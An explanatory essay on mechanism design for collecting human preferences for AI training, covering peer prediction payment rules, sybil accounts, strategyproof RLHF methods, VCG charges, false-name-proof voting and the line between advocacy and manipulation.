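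The rule relies on strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if most people prefer A to C and most prefer C to B, the majority for A over B must be larger than either of the other two. The Bradley–Terry model always meets this condition, which is why two majorities of 73% implied one of 88% in the earlier example.

Under this assumption, Chen, Feng and Yu prove that honesty is an equilibrium and that it pays at least as much as any other equilibrium in which everyone follows the same strategy. If everyone reports the opposite of what they think, they earn exactly as much as if they were all honest. Their proof doesn't rule out better-paying schemes in which people follow different strategies, but Chen, Feng and Yu think these would be hard to coordinate.

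Their proof also assumes that contributors start with no idea which item is more popular, so Ann's own preference is her best evidence about other people's. If she knows she is in a minority, honesty can cost her money. Suppose she prefers B to A, but knows that 73% of people prefer A to C and 73% prefer C to B. On average, she would lose 0.92 points by answering honestly and gain 0.92 by choosing A. Chen, Feng and Yu consider their assumption reasonable when people mostly agree, as they might about the quality of chatbot answers, but warn that it may fail for polarised subjects such as politics.

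The researchers tried the rule on an existing dataset of people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. They used only the rankings of 249 women aged 30 to 49, mostly from the same part of Japan, because people similar to one another would fit the assumptions better. With the real rankings, more than 75% of the women earned a positive amount. When the researchers replaced everyone's answers with random ones, only about half did. A woman who answered at random while the others were honest would also have earned less.

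A version of the rule adapted to social networks gives a bonus for matching a friend's answer and a penalty for matching a stranger's. In a dataset of 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm, honest answers about whether people listened to Lady Gaga earned 0.37 on average, while random answers earned almost nothing.

Nobody in these datasets answered under this payment rule, so the tests show what it would have paid, not whether it makes people more honest. Even in the fairly uniform sushi group, almost a quarter of the women would have earned nothing or lost points by reporting their real tastes.

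### When people don't care about the average

These rules make honest answers earn the most on average, which isn't enough for people who care about something other than their average earnings. Under the peer truth serum, someone who prefers A three quarters of the time and answers honestly has a 10% chance of the $4 payment on each question. Always choosing B raises that chance to 25% but lowers their average earnings from $1.20 to $1.00. Someone who urgently needs $4 might reasonably lie. A bonus for reaching a certain total can also tempt people to lie.

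Zhang, Pennock and colleagues look for rules under which honesty gives people the best chance of reaching any earnings target. Such a rule works for anyone who prefers more money to less. A simple way to get one is to convert the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize. An average of $1.20 out of a possible $4 becomes a 30% chance of winning, and $1.00 becomes a 25% chance. People can then gain only by raising their chance of winning, so honesty is still best. But luck matters so much that a careful worker may earn less than a careless one. Dividing the questions into groups and holding a lottery for each reduces the role of luck.

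They also propose a rule called enforced agreement for questions with two options. The collector decides in advance how many times each answer should count. If each should count 50 times out of 100 and Ann chooses A 70 times, the collector randomly switches 20 of her A answers to B before counting her matches with another contributor. She then gains nothing by choosing the popular answer too often. The rule doesn't give the same guarantee for questions with three or more options. It might also be hard to explain to Ann why her pay depends on answers she didn't give.

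### When a lazy answer pays better

The researchers who designed these rules knew that people might all give the same answer, and many newer rules prevent this from paying. One approach subtracts a penalty for agreeing on different questions:

score = share of matches on the same question − share of matches on different questions

If everyone always chooses the first answer, they match 100% of the time on both the same question and different ones, so they score zero. If honest people agree 75% of the time on the same question and 50% of the time on different questions, they score 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25.

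But suppose everyone chooses the longer answer, which appears first half the time. Their choices always match on the same question and match half the time on different questions, so they score 0.5. They earn twice as much as honest contributors without reading anything.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that this weakness is unavoidable if the rule relies only on contributors' reports and the collector doesn't know in advance how honest answers will be distributed. Such a rule can't distinguish agreement about quality from agreement about length. If reading takes effort, then under any such rule everyone is better off using the easy clue in some situations.

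This applies to the rule for comparisons too. People who always choose the longer answer never contradict one another, so they average 0.67 points per comparison if everyone takes Ann's, Ben's and Cara's roles equally often. In the example with majorities of 73%, 73% and 88%, honest people produce a contradiction about one time in eight and average 0.33 points.

Gao and colleagues recommend spot checks, which compare some of the reports with those of a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant who regrades some of the essays that students have marked. Everyone gets flat pay for unchecked work. To make honest effort worthwhile, the share of work to check is:

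share to check = cost of effort / (expected bonus if careful − expected bonus if lazy)

Suppose a contributor earns $5 for each checked answer that matches the trusted evaluator's. A careful person matches 90% of the time and a lazy one 50%, so being careful earns an extra $2 per check on average. If the extra effort costs the contributor 20 cents per answer, the collector needs to check at least 10% of the answers.

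Gao and colleagues found that every peer prediction rule they knew of needs more checks than flat pay does, even though the collector also learns something by comparing contributors. With flat pay, the checks only have to persuade one person to make an effort, while with peer prediction they also have to outweigh what that person would lose by making an effort when the others don't. This is a strong argument against using peer prediction for work that somebody can check, but on values a trusted evaluator's report is just another opinion.

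Chatbots have made the problem worse, because contributors no longer need to agree on a clue such as length and can instead ask the same chatbot without contacting one another. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the collector ask a chatbot the same questions, then compare contributors only within groups of questions that the chatbot answered the same way. Suppose the chatbot chose A on 100 questions. People who copied it chose A on all of them, so they match as often on different questions as on the same one, and score zero. Honest people still agree more on the same question, because they noticed things that the chatbot's answer doesn't reflect.

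The method needs no written text, so it could be useful for pairwise comparisons. In two datasets of subjective labels, human answers remained more closely related to one another than the chatbots' answers did, as long as the collector and the cheats used the same model. The method then detected simulated cheats who copied the chatbot or clicked at random on some questions. Zhang, Pang and colleagues doubt that it can catch people who form their own view and then decide when to replace it with the chatbot's.

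### When one person is their own peer

Paying people for matching others' answers assumes that each account belongs to a different person. Suppose a collector pays $1 to each of two accounts when they agree, and Ben owns both. He can choose answer A from both accounts every time, without reading the questions, and earn $2 per question.

Random matching makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. Suppose Ben owns 40 of 100 accounts under the peer truth serum and chooses B on all of them. Each of his accounts has a 39% chance of being matched with another of his, which pays $4. Otherwise it is matched with an honest person, who chooses B a quarter of the time, so it earns $1 on average. Ben therefore earns an average of about $2.18 per account per question, while honest contributors earn about $1.12.

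The more complicated rules don't stop him either. He can avoid the penalty for matching on different questions by having all his accounts follow the same random list of As and Bs. If he controls Ann's, Ben's and Cara's accounts under the rule for comparisons, he can invent any ranking that puts C in the middle, and "Ann" will earn 2 points every time.

Jurca and Faltings (2009), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, study attacks on a business review system in which one person controls multiple reports. They prove that a collector can make honesty the most profitable strategy even for someone who controls every report but one, as long as the remaining report is honest. But the collector must know how customers' experiences tend to be related and how many reports the attacker controls. In 5,000 simulated cases, the payments needed grew exponentially once one person controlled more than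 half the reports.

The attacker also has a separate experience to report through each account, like someone who has hired a plumber several times. Someone with 40 accounts in a survey about assisted dying has only one opinion. Even if the payments led that person to report it honestly every time, the collector would count it 40 times.

*Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction* (Chen, Shen and Zheng, 2020) proposes a rule for buying datasets that assumes the buyer verifies sellers' identities, so that each seller can submit only one dataset and receive one payment. A collector therefore needs good protection against duplicate accounts before using peer prediction.

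### Tests with real people

There is little field evidence, and Lehmann concludes that nobody should rely on these rules in science, policy or business yet. In one of the clearest tests, a 2014 MTurk experiment that he describes, participants received private information and reported it over many rounds, with pay that depended on one another's reports. They soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more, while a group with flat pay was more honest. Lehmann notes that the game was unusually easy to exploit. Honesty also took no effort, which favoured flat pay.

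Studies of the Bayesian truth serum look more encouraging, but most of them told participants that honesty would earn them the most without explaining the scoring. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method, since it would work just as well if the researchers never calculated a score. In one experiment, people making real donations gave 44% of their earnings. People asked what they would hypothetically donate said 77%, but those who were also told that honesty paid said 47%. In another experiment, 40% voted for a donation when it was real and 81% when it was hypothetical. Telling people that honesty paid reduced the hypothetical figure only to 66%.

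These results suggest that a simple message can reduce the temptation to look generous, but it seems to have less effect on answers to ordinary subjective questions. In a 2022 study that Lehmann reviews, it did not change people's answers about their own health and well-being, although it made them slightly less likely to accept an answer the researchers had preselected. In *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, Schoenegger and Verheyen failed to replicate an earlier finding that the method changed people's answers on rating scales.

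Weak evidence suggests that the scores themselves also matter. In an experiment without the message, participants saw their scores after each question and gradually claimed to recognise fewer made-up names. Two studies of the peer truth serum, one on students grading each other's work and one on online workers, found small improvements in data quality.

A collector can truthfully tell people that honest answers earn the most only if other contributors are honest and the payment method's assumptions hold. Lehmann considers the message potentially deceptive and warns that people may stop believing it. Members of a religious minority who lose money by answering sincerely would have good reason to doubt it.

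### Contributors who care about the result

All these guarantees apply to people who care only about their pay. Lehmann treats the desire to influence the final decision as a separate problem that needs different rules. Chen, Feng and Yu also exclude anyone who wants to distort the ranking.

In the earlier table, people who prefer A earn 27 cents more by being honest under the peer truth serum. Anyone who would pay more than that to have the chatbot favour B, or who is offered a larger bribe, therefore has a reason to lie. A buyer could reverse the 520–480 vote by bribing 21 people to switch sides, at a total cost of less than $6.

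The collector could multiply every payment by ten, so that lying costs $2.70 instead of $0.27. But this would also multiply what Ben earns from his 40 accounts by ten.

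## Can a real person steer the model by misreporting their values?

Suppose a collector asks five people how blunt a chatbot should be about faults in a user's writing, on a scale from 0 (very gentle) to 10 (brutal). They want 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9. If everyone answers honestly and the collector averages the answers, the setting is 5.2. But the person who wants 6 can raise the average to exactly 6 by reporting 10. Proof of personhood doesn't prevent this, because this is one real person with one account.

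The collector could instead use the median, the middle value when the answers are in order. Here the median is 5. The person who wants 6 can't raise it by reporting a higher number, and reporting less than 5 would lower it. Extra accounts can raise the median, though. If the same person reports 6 from three accounts, the answers are 2, 4, 5, 6, 6, 6 and 9, and the median is 6.

| What the person who wants 6 does | Average | Median |
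|---|---|---|
| Reports 6 | 5.2 | 5 |
| Reports 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Reports 6 from three accounts | 5.4 | 6 |

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting, whatever the others report. The median is strategyproof here because each person likes a setting less the further it is from their ideal. But it isn't false-name-proof, because someone can still move the median toward their ideal by reporting from extra accounts.

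Averaging gives nearly everyone a reason to exaggerate. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, explain that once people with different ideals have all adjusted to one another, at most one of them has a reason to report anything but an extreme. In this example, the reports become 0, 0, 5, 10 and 10. Their average, 5, is a reasonable compromise, but the individual reports make the group look far more divided than it is.

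### How one labeller can mislead RLHF

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the same idea to people who compare a model's answers. In their model, each labeller has private scores for how much they like each answer. An honest labeller chooses between answers with the Bradley–Terry probabilities that follow from those scores, while a strategic labeller chooses as if they had different scores. A training method is strategyproof if the following holds for every labeller, whatever data the others supply:

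expected satisfaction if honest ≥ expected satisfaction if misreporting

Both sides use the labeller's real scores. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that two existing methods fail this test. One estimates each labeller's scores and trains the model to maximise their total. Suppose Ann cares only about directness and Ben only about warmth. Answer A is moderately direct and moderately warm, while answer B is very direct and not warm at all.

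| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's real score | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Ben's real score | 0.50 | 0 |
| Total if Ann is honest | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Score Ann pretends to have | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total if Ann misreports | 0.50 | 0.75 |

If Ann is honest, the model gives answer A. If she pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes directness, it gives B, which she prefers.

The other labellers can lose far more than the liar gains. Suppose ten labellers care only about accuracy, and an accurate answer is worth 0.1 to each of them. An eleventh slightly prefers a useless answer, which is worth 0.01 to them and nothing to anyone else. The useless answer is also full of exclamation marks, which nobody cares about. If the eleventh labeller always chooses answers with more exclamation marks, the method will assign them a very strong preference for exclamation marks. That false preference can outweigh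 the other ten labellers' preference for accuracy. If the useless answer is chosen as a result, total satisfaction falls from 1 to 0.01.

This worst case needs ten people with weak preferences and one who can express a preference as strong as all of theirs combined. Still, it shows why pairwise comparisons don't prevent exaggeration. Even without being able to type in a 10, people can exaggerate a preference by choosing more consistently than they really would.

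Ordinary RLHF, which in effect runs a Borda count, can also give labellers a reason to misreport, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes. Suppose 55 people rank three answers in the order B, A, C and 45 rank them A, B, C. If everyone compares every pair, B wins 155 comparisons and A wins 145. Now suppose 11 of the 45 claim that C is better than B but answer truthfully in every comparison that involves A. B drops to 144 wins, and A comes first.

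A collector might catch people who misreport their values by using the comparison between B and C as a check question, since everyone honestly prefers B. But few questions of value include a comparison on which everyone honestly agrees.

### What a strategyproof method has to give up

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, every strategyproof method in some cases achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total satisfaction, where k is the number of labellers. With 100 labellers, the model may deliver only a hundredth of the satisfaction it could.

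The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s. If there are at least three options and people may rank them in any order, a strategyproof rule that doesn't use chance must either always follow the same person or limit the possible winners to at most two of the options. Strategyproof rules that use chance can only mix these two types.

Suppose each of five labellers has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to that labeller and almost nothing to the others. They all have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each. The second choice would give a total of 4.95, but a rule that follows one person picks that person's favourite, for a total of about 1. A rule limited to two answers may exclude the shared second choice.

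The theorem doesn't establish how much a strategyproof method would lose in ordinary cases. But a collector could reasonably prefer a rule that people sometimes manipulate over one that ignores nearly everyone.

Another option is to limit what people can gain by lying. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) does this under the assumption that each group cares only about how often the chatbot gives its favourite answer. A group then does best by naming its real favourite, although it may still gain a limited amount by misreporting the rest of its ranking.

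### A median for reward models

The median escapes the theorem in the bluntness example because people can't have just any preferences. Someone who wants 2 won't prefer 9 to 5. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a similar restriction to build a method they call Pessimistic Median of MLEs (MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate). It works as follows:

1. Use each labeller's comparisons to estimate how much weight they give to each trait of an answer, such as directness or length, with a margin of error.
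2. Take the median weight for each trait. Because the estimates are uncertain, this gives a range of possible medians.
3. Score each possible version of the chatbot using the medians in that range that are least favourable to it.
4. Choose the version with the best score.

The method depends on three main assumptions. How much a person likes an answer must be a weighted sum of traits the collector can already measure. The collector must be able to adjust each trait independently. Each labeller must compare answers that cover the whole range of ways the chatbot might behave.

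Ann could gain by lying because the two traits weren't independent. She had to choose between a moderately warm answer and a very direct one, so pretending to dislike warmth got her more directness. If the collector could set the chatbot's warmth and directness separately, she would gain nothing by lying about warmth.

Under these assumptions, the most a labeller can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of traits and n is the number of comparisons each labeller makes. Halving the possible gain therefore takes four times as many comparisons. The loss in average satisfaction grows roughly in line with:

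√(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

Adding labellers reduces the first part but increases the second. If the number of labellers doubles, each has to make four times as many comparisons to keep the second part from growing. That is a lot, given that participants in OpenAI's study saw at most 20 prompts each. The results are also purely theoretical, and the method treats every account as a separate labeller, so anyone who controls more than half the accounts can set every median.

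*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) gives a more hopeful result for ordinary RLHF. If labellers are completely decisive, they can lie about which answer they prefer but not about how strongly. RLHF then approaches a strategyproof rule that decides each issue separately. Real labellers hesitate, which leaves some room for manipulation, but not much if they are decisive on every question the chatbot will face. The result doesn't help in the example with 55 and 45 people, where the collector must pick one of three answers.

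### Charging people for their influence

A collector could still average people's reports but charge them for moving the average. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) charge, well known in auction theory, gives people a reason to report honestly by making each person pay for the loss their participation causes everyone else.

Suppose a setting d points from someone's ideal is as bad for them as losing d² dollars. Without the person who wants 6, the other four would get their average, 5, and their losses would total $26. If that person joins and reports honestly, the setting moves to 5.2 and the others' losses rise to $26.16. The person is charged the difference, 16 cents.

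| Report by the person who wants 6 | Setting | Loss from the setting | Charge | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.2 | $0.64 | $0.16 | $0.80 |
| 8 | 5.6 | $0.16 | $1.44 | $1.60 |
| 10 | 6 | $0 | $4.00 | $4.00 |

Exaggerating gets a better setting but costs more than it is worth, so honesty is best.

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes charging labellers in a way that makes honesty their best strategy, whatever the others do. Instead of choosing one answer, labellers divide 100% among the possible answers to show how much they like each one. The method assumes that each labeller wants the combined result to be close to their own opinion and dislikes paying.

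Charging contributors is hard in practice. Collectors usually have to pay people to take part, so they would probably have to deduct the charge from that payment. The deductions would fall mostly on people with unusual views. In the example, the person who wants 9 would owe $3.61 for an honest answer, while the person who wants 5 would owe a cent.

Money also matters less to some people than to others. If the person who wants 6 cared ten times as much about the setting relative to money, they would do best to report about 8.6. A wealthy person or a company could buy influence this way.

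Todo, Iwasaki and Yokoo (2011) add in *False-name-proof Mechanism Design without Money* that online payments may be impossible for security or banking reasons, and that law or ethics may rule them out in areas such as political decisions and kidney exchanges. Kleine Buening and colleagues looked for a method without financial incentives because they consider such incentives "often impractical".

Charges don't stop extra accounts either. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, point out that VCG charges aren't false-name-proof. If the person who wants 6 reports it honestly from ten accounts, the setting rises from 5.2 to 5.7, but the total charge falls from 16 cents to 6 cents. Each account pays almost nothing because adding it to the other nine changes the result very little.

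### Rules that extra accounts can't beat

Conitzer's *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (2007) identifies the voting rules that are false-name-proof, treat all options alike, and never make anyone better off by not voting. With two options, the best such rule picks an option if everyone votes for it and otherwise flips a fair coin.

If one person votes for A and one for B, a rule that treats the options alike must give each a 50% chance. If A had a better chance at 100 votes to 1, the person who prefers A could gain by opening 99 more accounts. To prevent this, the rule has to give each option a 50% chance at 100 to 1 as well, and also at 520 to 480 and 730 to 270.

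Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, consider a simpler cheat, who only repeats the same vote. If the rule is false-name-proof, a second identical vote can't help the person who casts it. It can't hurt them either if the rule satisfies participation, which means that no honest person does better by staying at home, because the second vote could have come from an honest person with the same opinion. The second vote therefore changes nothing, and the result depends on which opinions people hold but not on how many people hold them. Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that if people may rank the options in any order, no such rule can treat all the options alike without using chance.

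They also describe what is possible when people vote on a list of items, such as principles for a chatbot. If people judge each principle separately, the collector can adopt every principle that at least one person supports, or only those that everyone supports. Even these rules can fail if the principles interact. Bonifacio and Fioravanti give the example of someone on a hiring committee who would gladly hire either of two professors but expects chaos if the department hires both.

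Todo and colleagues consider rules that treat all accounts alike and never choose a setting that everyone would agree to change in the same direction. For a scale like the one for bluntness, they show that the collector has to fix a default in advance. If some people want less than the default and others want more, the result is the default. If everyone is on the same side of it, the result is the reported value closest to it. With a default of 3, the five people get 3, although four of them want a higher setting. A thousand more people who want 6 would make no difference as long as one person still wants 2. Tournesol's pull towards zero is similar but weaker, since enough trusted users can outweigh it.

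Whoever chooses the default therefore decides most controversial questions. A collector who lets anyone take part and can't limit extra accounts must either accept this or use a count that cheaters can inflate.

### When extra accounts cost something

As Mazorra Roig and Della Penna explain, standard theory implicitly treats extra accounts as infinitely expensive, while most work on false-name-proof rules treats them as free. The truth is usually in between. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, found the best rule for two options when everyone has one free vote and each extra vote has a cost. If both options have at least one vote and A is ahead, then:

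chance that A wins = 1/2 + c × (votes for A − votes for B), up to a maximum of 1

Here c is the cost of an extra vote divided by what winning is worth to a voter. An extra vote raises the chance of winning by at most c, so its expected benefit never exceeds its cost. If winning is worth $1,000 and an extra account costs $12.50, c is 0.0125, and a 40-vote lead is just enough to make A certain to win. If an account costs $1, the same lead gives A only a 54% chance of winning.

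This rule picks the majority's choice almost every time when enough people vote, because very close results become rare. But it assumes that each person who cheats pays the full cost of an extra account. If 500 supporters share that cost, c, each pays only a five-hundredth of it. Wagman and Conitzer's rule for this case therefore lets an extra vote raise the chance of winning by at most c divided by the number of supporters.

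| Honest vote | Chance that A wins if accounts are free | If c is 0.0125 and cheats pay alone | If c is 0.0125 and cheats share the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520–480 | 50% | 100% | 50.1% |
| 730–270 | 50% | 100% | 51.2% |
| 1,000–0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Raising the price of an account works much better against isolated cheats than against an organised group, whose members can share the cost. But they have to trust each other to pay, which may be hard for strangers online.

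Few collectors would let chance decide a 730–270 vote. *Evaluating Resistance to False-Name Manipulations in Elections* explores a more practical approach: accept some extra accounts and use statistics to judge whether the result is still reliable. Suppose 90% of 1,000 voters use one account and 10% use five, in the same proportions on both sides. If opinion is evenly split, chance alone will produce a lead of more than 114 accounts about one time in 20, compared with 62 if everyone uses one account. A collector could therefore ignore any lead smaller than 114. This doesn't protect against a campaign in which only one side opens extra accounts.

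### Do people actually misreport?

The theory assumes that people know how the collector combines their answers, can guess what others will say and care enough to lie. Puppe and Rollmann tested this in a laboratory. Groups of five divided a budget among three projects, and the researchers assigned each participant an ideal division. When the result was the average of the votes, participants tended to vote for extremes if they could easily see that this would help them. They were more honest when the result was a version of the median, though many still misreported when it made no difference to the result.

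The median amounts for three projects may not add up to the whole budget, so the researchers had to adjust them, which makes it possible to cheat. In one of their examples, the medians are 10, 10 and 60, which the rule scales up to 12.5, 12.5 and 75. A voter who wants 20, 20 and 60 can get that by reporting 35, 35 and 30. In the experiment, none of the participants who had an opportunity like this managed to exploit it. The median also left the groups better off overall, so a rule that is slightly open to manipulation may work well if the best lie is hard to find.

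People seem to vote more honestly when the vote decides something real. In *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2022), students at a German university divided actual money between a student bike shop and a campus garden. The researchers concluded that strategic behaviour was "much less prevalent in the field" than laboratory results suggest. Perhaps the students saw the vote as a chance to express an opinion, or the stakes were too low for them to bother voting strategically. A company that stood to gain or lose money from the result might behave differently.

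Ratings are harder to interpret. Park and colleagues suggest that users may give extreme ratings to pull an average towards their own view, but someone who gives a restaurant one star may simply have hated it. Real people can also spread a distortion without meaning to. The Living Library's *Social Influence Bias* summarises a randomised experiment on a social news site, in which seeing an earlier positive rating made users 32% more likely to rate something positively and raised final ratings by 25% on average. Users tended to correct false negative ratings, but they would amplify an early fake positive one. A collector can prevent this by hiding the results until people have answered.

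People may misreport in surveys to look good, as in the donation experiments described earlier, but this doesn't show that they want to influence anyone's decision.

The most direct example from AI training is the contractor who told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst answer on purpose. That is one person, and nobody seems to have measured how many contributors misreport their values to steer a model. Most contributors probably have little reason to do so. In a survey of 1,000 people, someone who reports 10 instead of 6 moves the average by only 0.004. They may also misjudge how others will answer. If the average is already above 6, exaggerating pushes it further from what they want.

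A group that misreports can move the average further than one person can. If 100 of the 1,000 people report 10 instead of 6, the average rises by 0.4. The Telegram channels that asked followers to vote against Community Notes show that such groups can form quickly, although some of the followers may sincerely have found the notes unhelpful.

### Where advocacy becomes manipulation

Organised groups aren't necessarily a problem. A charity for people with epilepsy might ask its members to join a survey about how chatbots should discuss seizures. Suppose two members who want a setting of 6 join the five people in the first example. The median moves from 5 to 6, as it did when one person opened two extra accounts, but now three people want 6.

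| What the organiser does | Are the judgments sincere? | Does each person count once? |
|---|---|---|
| Invites members to take part | Yes | Yes |
| Sends arguments that change some members' minds | Yes | Yes |
| Tells members to report 10 whatever they think | No | Yes |
| Pays people with no opinion to report 10 | No | Yes |
| Asks members to open second accounts | Possibly | No |

The first two are ordinary advocacy, and the rest are manipulation. A useful test is whether people would give the same answer if the organiser couldn't see or reward it. Secrecy matters too, because members who don't know a company is funding the campaign can't judge its arguments properly.

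Exaggeration by sincere supporters is less clear-cut. Many people consider tactical voting a normal part of elections, and someone who knows that a collector will average the ratings may think it naive to report an honest 6 when opponents are reporting 0. The collector is partly responsible if it asks for honest opinions but counts them like votes. It could explain how it will use the answers and, where possible, choose a rule such as the median, under which people gain nothing by exaggerating and organisers gain nothing by telling members to report 10.

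Even honest advocacy can make a sample unrepresentative. If the charity brings 300 members to a survey of 1,000 people, their answers may be good evidence of what people with epilepsy want but poor evidence of what the public wants. Deleting those answers would punish people for being organised. Instead, the collector could ask everyone how they heard about the survey, report the charity's members separately and use a random sample to estimate what everyone else thinks.
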